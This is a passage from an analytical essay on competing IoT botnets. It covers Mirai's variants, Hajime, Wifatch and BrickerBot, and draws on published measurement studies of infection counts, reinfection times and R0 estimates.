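Jha posted the source code on 30 September 2016. According to the plea agreement, he wanted "plausible deniability" if investigators found the code on his computers. Flashpoint's Allison Nixon had already guessed at this motive, calling the release "a smoke screen" in CNN's *Internet megacannon failed to take down Trump and Clinton websites* (2016). By then, five weeks after the release, Flashpoint was seeing Mirai bots receive commands from 52 different locations. Liu and Wang analysed more than 32,000 samples in *Tracking Mirai variants* (2018).

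Antonakakis and colleagues separated the botnets by extracting the names and addresses of command servers from their samples and looking for others that had shared hosting with them. This produced 33 clusters with no shared infrastructure. There were probably fewer than 33 operators. Bursztein, one of the study's co-authors, notes in the retrospective *Inside the infamous Mirai IoT Botnet* that some clusters attacked the same unusual targets.

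These were the five largest clusters, judged by how often devices looked up their servers on the busiest day at one American internet provider:

| Cluster | Lookups on busiest day | Known for |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 61,440 | Attacking Dyn, a company that directed traffic to Amazon, Netflix and Twitter |
| 1 | 58,335 | Being the original botnet, which attacked Krebs and the hosting company OVH |
| 2 | 36,378 | Attacking the Liberian telecom company Lonestar; spreading through a router flaw |
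| 13 | 9,657 | Nothing recorded |
| 7 | 9,467 | Searching for the same router flaw |

The clusters peaked on different days, so these figures cannot be converted into shares. They also come from the United States, which was not among the ten countries with the most infections in September.

Cluster 1 dominated the lookups in late September and early October, then clusters 2 and 6 replaced it in mid-October. The two newcomers may have grown mostly by infecting devices that nobody was defending, rather than by defeating the original. Jha had announced his retirement when he posted the code, and prosecutors date the end of the conspiracy to about 4 October. Infections lasted only hours, so an unattended botnet would soon have lost most of its devices to restarts.

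All of these botnets removed and locked out other versions of Mirai, so none had much of an advantage once a device was occupied. Devices probably passed from one Mirai botnet to another mainly through recapture after a restart, but the lookup records can't confirm this because they don't follow individual devices.

New features did not reliably help. Cluster 23 added passwords to its list faster than most but ranked 19th of the 33 clusters by lookups. Cluster 6 had the highest peak, and the researchers found no sign that its program had changed over time. If its code gave it no advantage, the difference must have come from its operators, who may have had better loaders, more servers or more time. Each copy still inherited the address of its botnet's servers, so a botnet with better servers could outgrow one with an otherwise identical program.

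The operators also attacked one another's servers. In October 2016, IBTimes UK's *Mirai botnet hackers unleash cyber turf war, enslave Chinese firm's surveillance cameras* reported that researchers had seen an older Mirai botnet flooding another's command server. Antonakakis and colleagues found that Mirai botnets had attacked 47 of 484 command server addresses. They also grouped the servers by the attacks each had ordered, and 28% of the groups contained at least one server that had been attacked. Some of these attacks may not have been hostile, because Bursztein calls the most frequently attacked server a known decoy.

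Competition split the infected devices into smaller botnets run by more operators, which weakened their attacks without reducing the number of infections. In November, CyberScoop's *Mirai botnet ‘fracturing,’ weakening say researchers* reported Flashpoint's estimate that the largest botnet had 92,000 to 96,000 devices, compared with more than 300,000 for the original. If the total was still between 200,000 and 300,000, the largest botnet held between a third and a half of it. Flashpoint concluded that there were too many would-be controllers and too few new devices. The security company Rapid7, which counted infections by a different method, found that the total was rising that same week.

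### The strain behind the Deutsche Telekom outage

One solution to a shortage of devices was to find some that the other botnets could not enter. According to the plea agreement, Jha and his partners had also tried this, looking for undisclosed flaws so that they would not have to compete for the devices that had them.

On 26 November 2016 the telescope began recording Mirai probes of a service that internet providers use to manage customers' routers remotely. Some routers had a flaw that let an attacker run programs through this service, even if the login password was strong. Total infections rose to about 600,000 within days.

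These were mostly new hosts, since the total would not have risen if the new strain had only taken devices from other Mirai botnets. If the older botnets kept their 200,000 to 300,000 devices, the strains using the router flaw accounted for between half and two thirds of all infections at the peak. The locations of the infections also suggest that the hosts were new. British and Irish providers, which had accounted for few infections until then, suddenly appeared among the ten most infected networks and had dropped back by 10 December.

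The attack also knocked about 900,000 Deutsche Telekom routers offline. Most of them probably failed without ever becoming working bots. News reports often gave 900,000 as the number infected, but that is about 50% more than the telescope's peak for all Mirai botnets worldwide. Daniel Kaye, the British hacker responsible, told a German court that he had never meant to break the routers. As Bursztein recounts, he had wanted to use them in attacks. A crashed router was useless to him, and the failure alerted its owner and the provider.

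Kaye also admitted being paid to attack Lonestar, so his botnet was probably cluster 2. At the American provider, lookups for cluster 2 had peaked on 21 October, five weeks before the new strain appeared. The largest burst of growth in Mirai's history barely appeared in that provider's records, because the affected routers were mainly in Europe. The succession from cluster 1 to clusters 2 and 6 is inferred from the same records, and records from Brazil or Vietnam might show a quite different pattern.

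### Why the number of infections fell

The peak in November and the longer decline that followed had different causes. Deutsche Telekom released a patch within days, and its routers could update themselves. Antonakakis and colleagues think the patch and these automatic updates best explain the fall from the peak, which was gradual perhaps because each router had to restart before the patch took effect. Neither Kaye nor anyone else could recapture a patched router through the same flaw.

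The fall from about 300,000 infections in September to 100,000 in February is harder to explain. Competition among Mirai botnets could not have caused it directly, because a camera that passed from one to another kept sending probes with the same mark. Attacks on servers could have contributed indirectly, because a botnet that loses its loader gains no new devices while restarts keep clearing the malware from its old ones. But those devices would still have been open to infection by all the other botnets, as a researcher at the antivirus company Avast pointed out to CyberScoop.

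Losses to other malware are more plausible. A device would have dropped out of the count if it was taken over by Bashlite, by a Mirai variant with a rewritten scanner, or by Hajime, a program that locked down devices without attacking anyone.

The strongest clue is that infections fell much more in some networks than in others. Between 21 September and 28 February, Telefónica Colombia lost 38,589 bots, or 98.5% of its total. The Vietnamese provider VNPT lost 90%, and Claro, in Latin America, lost 80%. These three account for about 30% of all losses, while some other networks gained bots, including Telefónica's in Argentina. Antonakakis and colleagues took this as a sign that certain providers had acted. A provider can block remote logins to all its customers at once, whereas a rival botnet that scans at random should take devices from every network it can get into.

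Events in the United States support this explanation. Rapid7 saw infections on Verizon's and Comcast's networks drop noticeably starting on 2 November, and thought both companies were probably filtering the traffic or cleaning up devices.

Intervention by providers therefore probably accounts for much of the decline, but the data don't exclude rival malware. Providers often give all their customers the same router, so a rival that could infect that model could also have removed Mirai from a single provider's network. Repeatedly testing whether the Colombian addresses accepted remote logins could have helped to distinguish the two causes. A provider's block would have made every device unreachable at once and kept them all unreachable, whereas a rival that locked devices as Mirai did would have left them briefly open after each restart.

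## Thirty-nine Mirai variants measured in early 2018

The records from 2016 and 2017 give only rough sizes for the competing Mirai botnets. *Examining Mirai's Battle over the Internet of Things* (Griffioen and Doerr, 2020) followed individual devices from one botnet to the next in early 2018. By then, Mirai's published source code had led to many variants, including MIORI, JOSHO and MASUTA. Their developers had mostly kept the scanner and changed the passwords, the server addresses and the name. The study covered 39 of these variants and is probably the most detailed record of Mirai botnets competing for the same devices.

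### Dating each infection

For six weeks, 7,500 honeypots imitated insecure devices on home, business and cloud networks. They recorded 300 million login attempts from 203,920 addresses. The attempts also showed which variant each attacker was running. To check whether a password has worked, a Mirai bot tries to run a program with a made-up name on the device, which returns a recognisable error if the login succeeded. Most people who reused the code used their own variant's name as the program name.

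A network telescope of about 65,000 addresses showed how long each infection lasted. Every time Mirai starts on a device, it picks two random values and includes them in every scan packet it sends until it stops. When the values coming from an address changed, one infection had usually ended and another had begun.

A flaw in Mirai's random number generator let Griffioen and Doerr work out when each infection had started. The generator starts from the device's clock reading and a few of its internal numbers. These could in theory combine in about 2^94 ways, but most of the digits were predictable, which left about four billion possibilities. Griffioen and Doerr could search these in a tenth of a second to find the combination that would have produced the packets they received. That combination included the clock reading, so they knew the second at which the program had started. They inferred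 the end of an infection from when the packets stopped, which is less exact.

The honeypots missed few attackers. A large network operator checked its own traffic records for a day and found only 2.9% more addresses guessing passwords than the honeypots had seen. The missed attackers may not be typical, because some malware authors had programmed their bots to skip networks where researchers might be watching. OWARI, for example, avoided the business network that held some of the honeypots.

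The variant names don't reliably identify operators. Lingenfelter, Vakilinia and Sengupta, in *Analyzing Variation Among IoT Botnets Using Medium Interaction Honeypots* (2020), ran three honeypots for 40 days in early 2019 and found that the same loaders often installed several Mirai variants. One address delivered 29 different files. They suggest that operators were trying out different programs, or that one hacker had taken over another's loader. In the 2018 data, the variants XWIFZ and AKUMA shared many of their loaders, so a device that switched between them may have stayed with the same operator. Devices infected with the variant named MIRAI could also have had different operators, since anyone could run the published code under that name.

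### Frequent reinfection, infrequent takeovers

Griffioen and Doerr counted an average of 27,182 new infections and 26,757 cleanings a day. Routers stayed infected for 12 hours on average, usually until a restart. Six weeks at this rate comes to about 1.1 million infections, or five or six for each address in the study.

Hosts that had been infected before accounted for 88.5% of new infections. This figure includes devices that caught the same variant again, so it doesn't show that variants took most of their hosts from rivals. About 175,000 hosts had only one variant during the study. About 28,000, or 14%, switched from one variant to another at least once.

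An infection typically ended within a day, but most devices did not change variants in six weeks. Chance would not produce this pattern. If variants infected open devices in proportion to the number of hosts they already had, a device infected five times would get the same variant all five times in fewer than 1% of cases.

The true share of devices that one variant took over from another could be well above or below 14%, because the study mostly had to treat an address as a device. The random values in the packets can link two addresses only while an infection continues. A router that restarts may lose both its infection and its address, so its next infection seems to be on a different host. This inflates the number of hosts with only one variant, and the number that Griffioen and Doerr thought their owners had probably secured because they saw no further infection there. Reassigned addresses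 can also create false takeovers.

### The advantage of the previous variant

The next infection began an average of 33 hours after the previous one ended. When the same variant returned, the average was 1.5 hours. The 33-hour average includes these quick returns, so reinfection by a different variant must have taken more than 33 hours on average. For example, if half of all reinfections were by the same variant, the other half would have taken an average of 64.5 hours.

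Differences in botnet size can't explain such a gap on their own. Suppose several botnets scan at random, each at a steady rate, and the first to find an open device gets it. The largest botnet will win most often, but the average wait will be the same whichever botnet wins, because it is always the time until the first one arrives. The 1.5-hour returns therefore suggest that the previous variant had a more direct way back to the device.

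Mirai's design lets a variant return to a device quickly, because the operator's server already has the device's address and password and a loader can reinfect it without searching. Griffioen and Doerr suspected that some operators also noticed when a bot stopped checking in and reinfected the device immediately, but they couldn't confirm this from outside. Some devices may also have had unusual passwords that only one variant knew, which would explain why the same variant returned but not why it returned so quickly.

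Address changes may exaggerate the difference. In a related study, Griffioen found that infected devices moved to a new address after 33 hours on average, which is also the average reinfection time. Some of the long gaps could therefore be between infections of two different devices that used the same address at different times. Operators also can't use a saved address to find a device again after the provider reassigns it, so a quick return is most likely where addresses are stable.

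The previous occupant of a device, or incumbent, has an unusual advantage because its list of working addresses and passwords is stored on the operator's server, not in the program that runs on the device. Rivals therefore can't copy that list from a captured sample, as they could a better scanner or a better list of passwords to try.

Incumbency also slows selection. Frequent restarts give a better variant many chances to gain share, but if the previous variant usually returns within 1.5 hours, a rival has to find the device in that time. Each variant then regains most of the devices it loses, so the variants' shares change much more slowly than the infections on individual devices.

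### Botnet size and growth

Larger botnets also reinfected devices sooner after another variant had lost them. The correlation between a botnet's size and its reinfection time was −0.501, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. This explains about a quarter of the difference between variants, because the proportion of variance explained is the square of the correlation. Griffioen and Doerr say it explains half.

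Larger botnets tended to grow more slowly, though the overall correlation between size and growth was weak (−0.16). The correlation was negative for all eleven variants listed, ranging from −0.06 for MASUTA to −0.66 for OBJPRN.

These results are compatible because a larger botnet also has more hosts to replace. If two botnets with 10,000 and 1,000 hosts run the same program, and infections last 12 hours, the larger loses about 20,000 infections a day and the smaller about 2,000. The larger has ten times as many bots scanning, so it finds any particular open device about ten times sooner, but it also needs ten times as many devices to stay the same size. Neither botnet grows, and the ratio between them stays at ten to one. The selection coefficient in this simple case is therefore zero, even though the larger botnet reaches most open devices first.

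The first correlation compares large variants with small ones, while the separate figures for the eleven variants compare each variant with itself at different times. A botnet that fluctuates around 5,000 hosts will tend to shrink after reaching 7,000 and grow after falling to 3,000, which produces a negative correlation without any long-term decline. Griffioen and Doerr took the negative figures as a sign that the botnets were slowly losing control of devices. They may have been right, but total infections over time would be better evidence.

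### Devices with two variants at once

Some devices accept remote logins on a second port, which the original Mirai scanner tries about a tenth of the time. Mirai does not remove rivals from this port or lock it, so another variant can enter a device that Mirai already occupies.

Griffioen and Doerr found 8.9% of infected devices running several variants at the same time. Packets from both variants stopped simultaneously, as they would when a single device restarts, which distinguished these cases from two infected devices sharing an address.

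| Variant | Hosts seen during the study | Hosts shared with another variant |
|---|---:|---:|
| MIORI | 75,249 | 5,680 |
| JOSHO | 23,487 | 3,726 |
| MASUTA | 5,338 | 0 |
| SORA | 4,631 | 0 |

At the average rate, MASUTA and SORA would each have shared more than 400 hosts with other variants. Griffioen and Doerr concluded that the two variants' developers had noticed an oversight in Mirai and fixed it, so that MASUTA and SORA removed their rivals and kept others out. If so, this is the study's best evidence for displacement.

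But the researchers inferred the fix from the absence of rival variants. MASUTA and SORA may instead have infected devices that other variants couldn't enter because the devices had no second port or the other variants lacked the password. Analysts could distinguish between these explanations by reading the removal routines in captured samples, or by installing MASUTA on an isolated device that already had MIORI.

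Being better at removing rivals also doesn't seem to have made a botnet large. MIORI had 14 times as many hosts as MASUTA despite sharing thousands of them. Two programs on one camera can both scan and receive commands, so an operator who shares a device keeps some of its value. Two variants on one device may not even be rivals. Griffioen and Doerr's example is a host infected with both XWIFZ and AKUMA, which shared many of their loaders.

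### Variants that crashed their hosts

Some variants lost devices to restarts, with no rival involved. In one network, MIORI lasted an average of 106 minutes before the device restarted, and MASUTA lasted 32 minutes. In 99% of cases, neither ran for more than four hours. JOSHO lasted longer there, and the device-locking program Hajime lasted about nine times as long as the network's average infection.

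Griffioen and Doerr ruled out a power cut or an organised cleanup, because the devices became infected again at different times. They concluded that some variants were incompatible with the devices common in that network and caused many of the restarts. The devices themselves could explain part of the difference, since variants with different passwords get into different models, and some models may crash more often whatever they are running. But the same pattern appeared in many other networks.

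Stability matters because shorter infections lower R0. A variant that lasts 32 minutes must infect devices more than three times as fast as one that lasts 106 minutes to have the same R0. Each crash also lets other variants infect the device, although this matters less if the original variant returns quickly. If MIORI and MASUTA both returned after 1.5 hours in that network, MIORI would occupy a device about 54% of the time and MASUTA about 26%.

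A variant can do badly in one network and still succeed overall, as MIORI did. It was the most common variant in the study, and it dominated another large network throughout the period that Griffioen and Doerr plotted.

### MASUTA's extra password

MASUTA's growth in Vietnam shows how much one password could matter. Its author added the factory login of an old video recorder, which none of the other variants were trying. MASUTA then grew from 810 to 3,455 hosts there in a single day.

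The growth rate is the natural logarithm of 3,455/810, or 1.45 a day, which means doubling about every eleven and a half hours. If the total for all other variants stayed the same that day, the selection coefficient was also 1.45 a day. Growth at that rate could not have continued for long, because three more days of it would have taken MASUTA past 260,000 hosts, more than the study found for all variants together. MASUTA infected 5,338 hosts over the whole study and gained about half of them in Vietnam on that one day.

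MASUTA probably spread to unclaimed hosts rather than displacing rivals. If only MASUTA had the password, other variants could not have been on those recorders unless they had another way in. An exclusive password would also explain why MASUTA never appeared beside another variant. One Mirai strain had spread in a similar way in November 2016, when it infected routers through a new flaw.

Still, most infections in the study were on hosts that had been infected before. Griffioen and Doerr don't report the history of these 2,645, but their records might settle the question. If the same addresses had been sending another variant's packets the day before, MASUTA probably displaced that variant or recaptured the device in at least some cases. If they had sent no botnet's packets for weeks, the devices were probably new to all the botnets.

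MASUTA's own bots may also not have found the recorders. Griffioen and Doerr saw several variants gain many hosts very suddenly, although thousands of bots scanning at random should find devices at a fairly steady rate. They thought loaders were partly responsible. If an operator had collected a list of recorders and infected them all in one day, the 1.45 would measure the loader's speed rather than how fast the bots reproduced.

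AKUMA had a similar niche in Japan, where its infections were heavily concentrated. Its list had 17 logins that no other variant used, including one for a mobile router that was popular there. Each bot makes only a limited number of guesses per device, so adding a password may mean dropping one that works elsewhere. Some operators seem to have adjusted for this, since bots running MIORI, MIRAI and JOSHO used different password lists in different networks. A single variant name could therefore cover several competing versions.

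### Copied passwords

A new password gives a variant an advantage only until other malware authors learn it, and anyone running a honeypot can see which passwords a bot tries. Griffioen and Doerr recorded which variant used each new password first and which ones used it later. Every major variant except MIRAI adopted passwords that had first appeared in other variants.

The two largest variants, MIRAI and MIORI, mostly used passwords they had introduced. Smaller variants such as OBJPRN copied more passwords and introduced fewer, and Cult got most of its borrowed passwords from JOSHO. The large variants copied only from other large ones. Griffioen and Doerr saw this as evidence that malware authors watched their competitors and learned from them.

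The data collection method may partly explain the apparent hierarchy. A variant with 75,000 bots will try a new password on a honeypot sooner than one with 500. If both start using the password on the same day, the smaller one will probably appear to have copied it from the larger. Malware authors could also have taken passwords from a shared source, such as a published list. Some variants were already closely related. Lingenfelter and colleagues found that iDosYou was nearly identical to daddyl33t, with a few added routines.

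Some direct copying is still very likely, because it was easy and many passwords spread. Copying should reduce the difference between variants and move the selection coefficient towards zero, without necessarily reversing the first variant's gains. Griffioen observed in the thesis that a variant that took over many devices in a network tended to stay dominant there for a long time. A copier would have the right password but would still have to find the devices, and the first variant's operator would already have a list of them.

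### Whether the botnets sustained themselves

Griffioen and Doerr report as their most surprising finding that these botnets "are not self-sustaining" and would die out if operators stopped starting new infections from their servers. This conflicts with their reported R0 of 1.0033, since an infection with an R0 above 1 can sustain itself. In the later thesis, Griffioen instead describes Mirai as "only barely self-sustaining".

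Neither description follows from the data. Griffioen and Doerr don't explain how they calculated 1.0033, and dividing the average number of new infections by the average number of cleanings gives 1.016. The two averages differ by only 425 a day, while both daily counts typically varied by more than 18,000 from one day to another. Six weeks of such data aren't enough to distinguish either ratio from exactly 1.

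A ratio near 1 is also weak evidence about R0, because new infections and cleanings balance whenever the number of infected devices is steady. Even a botnet with an R0 of 4 would have a ratio of 1 once its size levelled off.

An R0 of 1.0033 would be hard to reconcile with the rest of the study. In the simplest model, the infected fraction levels off at 1 − 1/R0, which would be 0.33%. With about 27,000 infections a day, each lasting around 12 hours, about 13,500 devices were infected at any time. If those were 0.33% of the vulnerable devices, there would be about 4 million vulnerable devices, nearly all of them uninfected. Bots scanning at random would then mostly find devices that had never been infected, but 88.5% of the infections were on hosts that had been infected before. Griffioen and Doerr thought it highly unlikely that large groups of undiscovered devices remained.

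The scanning speed suggests a higher R0. A typical infected device reached the 65,000-address telescope every seven minutes, so it was scanning roughly 157 addresses a second. In 12 hours it would try about 6.8 million addresses, or one in every 630 on the internet. If 20,000 vulnerable devices were all open, one bot would find about 32 of them. Even if only one in ten of those led to an infection, R0 would be about 3. The estimate is rough because bots scanned at very different speeds and nobody knows how often their password guesses succeeded.

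A later experiment also makes an R0 barely above 1 unlikely. In March and April 2021, Griffioen ran a server that answered Mirai's scans as if it were an open device and tied up 48% of the infected devices with useless connections. This cut password guessing across the internet roughly in half. If R0 had been 1.0033, halving the guessing should have lowered it to about 0.5, and the number of infections should have collapsed within days. Instead, the average time between infections rose only from 12.1 to 14.6 hours, and the server kept trapping thousands of devices for weeks.

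Griffioen's explanation is that most vulnerable devices were already infected and the botnets had more guessing capacity than they needed, which would mean that R0 was well above 1. But if loaders were reinfecting most devices from saved lists, slowing the bots' scanning would have had little effect even with an R0 below 1. The 1.5-hour returns and the sudden jumps in botnet size suggest that loaders did much of the reinfecting. So the botnets may have depended on their operators, but the reported R0 is not evidence that they did.

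To find out, researchers would need to know what fraction of new infections started from a bot's own discovery rather than from a list. These categories partly overlap, because the bots had originally found many of the listed devices.

Mirai survived in the following years. *Revisiting Mirai* (Ali, 2024) describes the main botnet as less active but still a major source of internet scanning. Censys' *Mirai and Its Heirs* reports that attackers still widely exploit factory passwords nearly ten years after the source code came out. This survival doesn't settle the question either, since people kept releasing new variants and running loaders for them. Mozi provides a more direct test because it kept spreading without its operators.

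## Programs that closed or destroyed devices: Wifatch, Hajime and BrickerBot

Three programs competed with Mirai for the same kinds of devices, with no apparent plan to make money from them. Wifatch and Hajime infected insecure devices and kept other malware out, while BrickerBot made the devices unusable. A criminal botnet could not use a device that one of these programs held or had destroyed, so in principle they could have shrunk Mirai without disrupting its servers.

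### Wifatch

A security researcher first noticed Wifatch in 2014, running on his home router. According to Symantec (2015), Wifatch logged in to devices with weak passwords, removed several well-known families of malware and shut down the remote login service. It replaced that service with a message telling the owner to change the password and update the device's software. The infected devices passed updates to one another over a peer-to-peer network, which Symantec monitored for months without seeing it used for an attack.

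Wifatch's protection ended when the device restarted. In *Benevolent malware?*, Wanner (2016) describes finding Wifatch on a device in November 2016 while looking for a Mirai bot. A message to the device's owner said that a restart would remove Wifatch, and that without better security the device would catch Wifatch again "or more harmful software".

The one lasting change Wifatch could make was to set Dahua video recorders to restart every week. Symantec guessed that it relied on restarts because it couldn't defend these recorders properly. Weekly restarts would have done little against Mirai, whose infections usually lasted less than a day.

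Symantec estimated in 2015 that Wifatch had infected tens of thousands of devices. In early 2016 the White Team, which wrote Wifatch, put the number at 50,000 to 70,000, and Softpedia reports that a Symantec researcher confirmed this. The White Team was then trying to take devices from Lizard Squad, a group that sold attacks. Softpedia gives the size of Lizard Squad's botnet as 150,000 to 200,000 devices, and The Hacker News (2016) gives 120,000 to 150,000. Both figures came from Lizard Squad itself, so they can't be used to work out how many devices it lost.

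Wifatch was also too big to install on many small routers. The White Team planned to have its 60,000 infected devices log in to these routers and clean them from outside, which would have left no program on them to protect them afterwards.

### Hajime

Rapidity Networks first described Hajime in October 2016, weeks after the release of Mirai's source code. According to Symantec's *Hajime worm battles Mirai for control of the Internet of Things* (2017), it tried the same usernames and passwords as Mirai, plus two more. Once installed, it blocked four ports, including those used for remote logins and for managing routers. It also displayed a signed message from its author: "Just a white hat, securing some systems." It had no attack code, and researchers had recorded no attacks from it by early 2019.

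The most detailed measurements come from *Measurement and Analysis of Hajime, a Peer-to-peer IoT Botnet* (Herwig, Harvey and colleagues, 2019). Hajime had no command server. Its bots found one another through the public network BitTorrent users rely on to share files, and downloaded updates from one another. To find an update, a bot searched for a code calculated from the file's name and the date. Herwig and colleagues calculated the same codes, used them every 16 minutes to collect the addresses of bots offering the files, and connected to each one.

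Before transferring a file, two Hajime bots exchange public keys, which are long numbers used for encryption. Each infection generates its own key, so Herwig and colleagues counted each key as one bot. The key stays the same when a bot's address changes, and it distinguishes bots that share an address. In one ten-day period, Chinese bots averaged almost four to an address and South Korean bots about 20, while each Brazilian bot used 1.3 addresses on average. But a device gets a new key when Hajime reinfects it after a restart or when it installs a new version of Hajime's main program, so this method can count the same device more than once.

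Herwig and colleagues collected 10.5 million keys between late January and the end of May 2018. Until late March, only about 40,000 bots were active at any time. The median infection lasted about five hours.

Restarts may not explain all of this turnover. An earlier study found that home routers restarted about once a month in rich countries and about once a day in developing ones. If restarts alone ended infections, American infections should have lasted longer than Indian or Brazilian ones, but they were generally shorter. Rivals may have removed some of them, or the researchers may have lost contact with the bots, but the keys don't show which.

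The high turnover helps explain why estimates of Hajime's size differed so much. In April 2017 Symantec estimated tens of thousands of devices, while Kaspersky's *300,000 obeying devices* reported 297,499. Kaspersky's figure was a running total of every device found during its research, so both could be right. SecurityWeek's *Hajime IoT Worm Appears to be Work of White Hat Hacker* gives an earlier estimate by Rapidity Networks of 130,000 to 185,000, which is hard to reconcile with the later measurements unless it was also a running total.

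By early 2018 Hajime was probably larger than the Mirai variants it competed with. Griffioen and Doerr's figures imply that about 13,500 devices had one of their 39 variants at any given time, about a third of Hajime's 40,000. The two estimates used different methods, and the Mirai figure may be too low because it relies on addresses.

### A new way in

On the afternoon of 24 March 2018, Hajime's author released an update that let bots on one common type of processor infect routers made by MikroTik. The update exploited a flaw made public by a leak of CIA hacking tools. Most bots checked for updates at midnight GMT. Herwig and colleagues counted an average of 42,674 active bots in the last hour before midnight and 71,026 in the first hour after it. A day later there were 93,467.

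The botnet grew this fast because tens of thousands of existing bots received the new exploit almost simultaneously. A new variant starting from one device would have taken much longer. A selection coefficient calculated from the numbers of old and new versions of Hajime would also be misleading, because nearly all bots switched to a new main program within about a day of its release by downloading it, not because bots running it infected more devices.

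The new bots were mostly on devices that Hajime had not been able to enter before. The number of bots in Russia rose from about 500 to nearly 6,000 within half a day. Among the infected devices that the scanning service Censys could reach, MikroTik's share rose from 0.8% on 23 March to 80% on 25 March. The true share was probably lower, since the botnet only roughly doubled. It's not clear whether these routers had been free of malware or Hajime took some of them from rivals.

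On 8 May Hajime added another exploit, for a type of fibre-optic router whose flaws had become public ten days earlier. The number of active bots peaked at 95,746 the next day, but on 31 May the average was only 42,042, about the same as before either exploit. Owners may have updated their routers, or rival malware may have taken them over. Both new exploits used the routers' web pages, and Hajime did not block the usual web ports, so a rival with the same exploit could probably have infected a router after Hajime did.

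Hajime originally could not survive a restart of the device, and researchers disagree about whether it later could. Herwig and colleagues report that an update on 26 March 2018 let it start again automatically on the most common type of processor, but Böck and colleagues, who tracked it later, say that it does not survive restarts. Hajime's author may have removed the feature, or it may not have worked. The median infection lasted 5.6 hours in a quiet period before the update and 6.9 hours in one after it. These figures don't show whether the feature worked, because a bot that came back after a restart would probably have generated a new key and looked like a new infection.

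### BrickerBot

In March 2017 the security company Radware recorded 1,895 attempts in four days to destroy one of its honeypots. *“BrickerBot” Results In Permanent Denial-of-Service* (2017) describes how the attackers logged in with factory passwords, as Mirai did, then overwrote the device's storage and cut off its internet connection. According to Radware's *BrickerBot – The Dark Knight of IoT*, when the company tried the same commands on a real camera of a kind that Mirai could infect, the camera stopped working, and neither a restart nor a factory reset brought it back.

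BrickerBot didn't copy itself to the devices it attacked, so it was not a replicator. A program that destroys its host immediately can't spread from it, and BrickerBot's author avoided this problem by attacking from other machines. The author later claimed to have used hundreds of thousands of routers belonging to internet providers. Radware's *BrickerBot: Back With A Vengeance* (2017) counted at most 15 devices behind the attacks Radware could see during the first 12 hours of a new version in April.

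The only counts of devices BrickerBot destroyed come from its author, who used the name Janit0r. Silicon UK reports that Janit0r claimed about 200,000 by January 2017 and more than two million by late April. In *Internet Chemotherapy*, a retirement statement from December 2017, Janit0r claimed more than ten million. Radware could not verify the numbers, but others repeated them. Trend Micro's *Silex Malware Bricks IoT Devices with Weak Passwords*, for example, mentions in passing that BrickerBot "hit millions". Silex was a later imitation of BrickerBot, and its author also left a note saying the aim was to keep the devices from other hackers.

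Some outages support parts of the author's story. In April 2017, thousands of customers of Sierra Tel, a Californian internet provider, lost their connections when one model of modem failed. Tripwire says the repairs took almost two weeks. The author says a Mirai botnet reached the modems first and BrickerBot followed, which would mean that neither program kept them.

BrickerBot's author also claimed a part in the Deutsche Telekom outage of November 2016, saying that an early version had disconnected the routers. This is harder to believe, because the SANS Internet Storm Center cites a test in which one of the affected models wasn't vulnerable to the attack and froze under the traffic. BrickerBot's commands couldn't have run on that model, though they might have run on others.

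Outsiders can detect the destruction of devices on a large scale. In October 2023 someone disabled hundreds of thousands of routers at the American provider Windstream, and Mobile Europe reports that internet scans confirmed a sharp drop in visible devices. BrickerBot's author claimed to have disabled more than a million cameras and video recorders, mainly from Hikvision and Dahua, in three weeks of autumn 2017. Researchers might be able to check this claim against similar scans from that year.

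### Occupied, immunised and destroyed hosts

A program can keep a host from its rivals by occupying it, by immunising it or by destroying it. The effect on a rival is the same as long as the host stays unavailable. Suppose Mirai's R0 is 4, so that it would level off at three quarters of all hosts. If another program always holds a quarter of them, Mirai levels off at half. In this simple model, where bots scan at random, the infected fraction is

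1 − h − 1/R0

where h is the fraction of hosts kept out of reach. Every host withheld costs Mirai one infection, and Mirai dies out only when h reaches 1 − 1/R0, here three quarters. Epidemiologists call this the herd immunity threshold. Only hosts that Mirai could otherwise have infected count towards h.

Occupying, immunising and destroying a host keep it unavailable to other malware for different lengths of time. Wifatch and Hajime mostly occupied hosts, and had to reinfect them before rivals did after each restart. Immunising a host means removing the weakness that let malware in, as Welchia did by installing Microsoft's patch. Wifatch only asked owners to remove it. BrickerBot's author claimed to try securing each device first and to destroy it only as "plan B", but nobody seems to have measured how often the attempts to secure devices worked.

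A destroyed device remains unavailable until its owner repairs or replaces it. The replacement may be more secure or may have the same factory password. BrickerBot disabled modems at the Indian provider BSNL in July 2017, but the provider soon had them working again. Loeb (2017) cites a local newspaper's report that the reset modems were still vulnerable, even with new passwords.

### Whether Mirai lost devices to them

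The number of Mirai infections fell by about 200,000 between September 2016 and February 2017, while Hajime was spreading with nearly the same passwords. Hajime very likely took some of those devices, but probably not most of them. A year later, Hajime held about 40,000 devices at a time. If it held as many during Mirai's decline, and Mirai could have infected all of them, Hajime would account for about a fifth of the loss.

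The locations of the infections don't fit a large takeover well either. Mirai's biggest known losses were at providers in Colombia and Vietnam. Infosecurity Magazine's *Mirai-Busting Hajime Worm Could be Work of White Hat* lists Brazil, Iran, Thailand and Russia as the countries with the most Hajime infections in April 2017. Herwig and colleagues cite other studies from early 2017 that placed Vietnam in the top three, so Hajime may have taken over some Vietnamese devices. By 2018 Vietnam had only 0.4% of Hajime's keys. If the studies are comparable, Hajime had lost most of its Vietnamese devices too, which suggests that providers had blocked access for both programs.

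Hajime and Mirai both exploited the router flaw behind the outbreak of November 2016. Herwig and colleagues counted failed attempts on devices that weren't vulnerable, which left traces in the internet's central name servers. Between the outbreak and April 2018, 96.6% of the recorded attempts came from Hajime and 3.3% from Mirai. Because these are shares of failed attempts to use one exploit, they don't establish that Hajime held more devices than Mirai.

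Existing data may allow a better test. Hajime began using that flaw widely on 11 January 2017, and the number of its addresses visible in the name server records rose from 2,275 to 4,031 within hours. The telescope that tracked Mirai was still running. If Mirai's infections dropped that day in the networks where Hajime grew, and not elsewhere, this would be good evidence that Hajime displaced Mirai.

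BrickerBot's author pointed to a fall in large attacks. The network company Akamai had reported 89% fewer attacks above 100 gigabits per second in early 2017 than in early 2016. Mirai didn't exist in early 2016, so this comparison can't show that Mirai was shrinking. The author's other figures are more relevant. Akamai's largest recorded attack fell from 517 gigabits per second in late 2016 to 120 in early 2017, and the following quarter had no attack above 100. But Mirai's split into smaller botnets and blocking by providers would also have made the largest attacks smaller.

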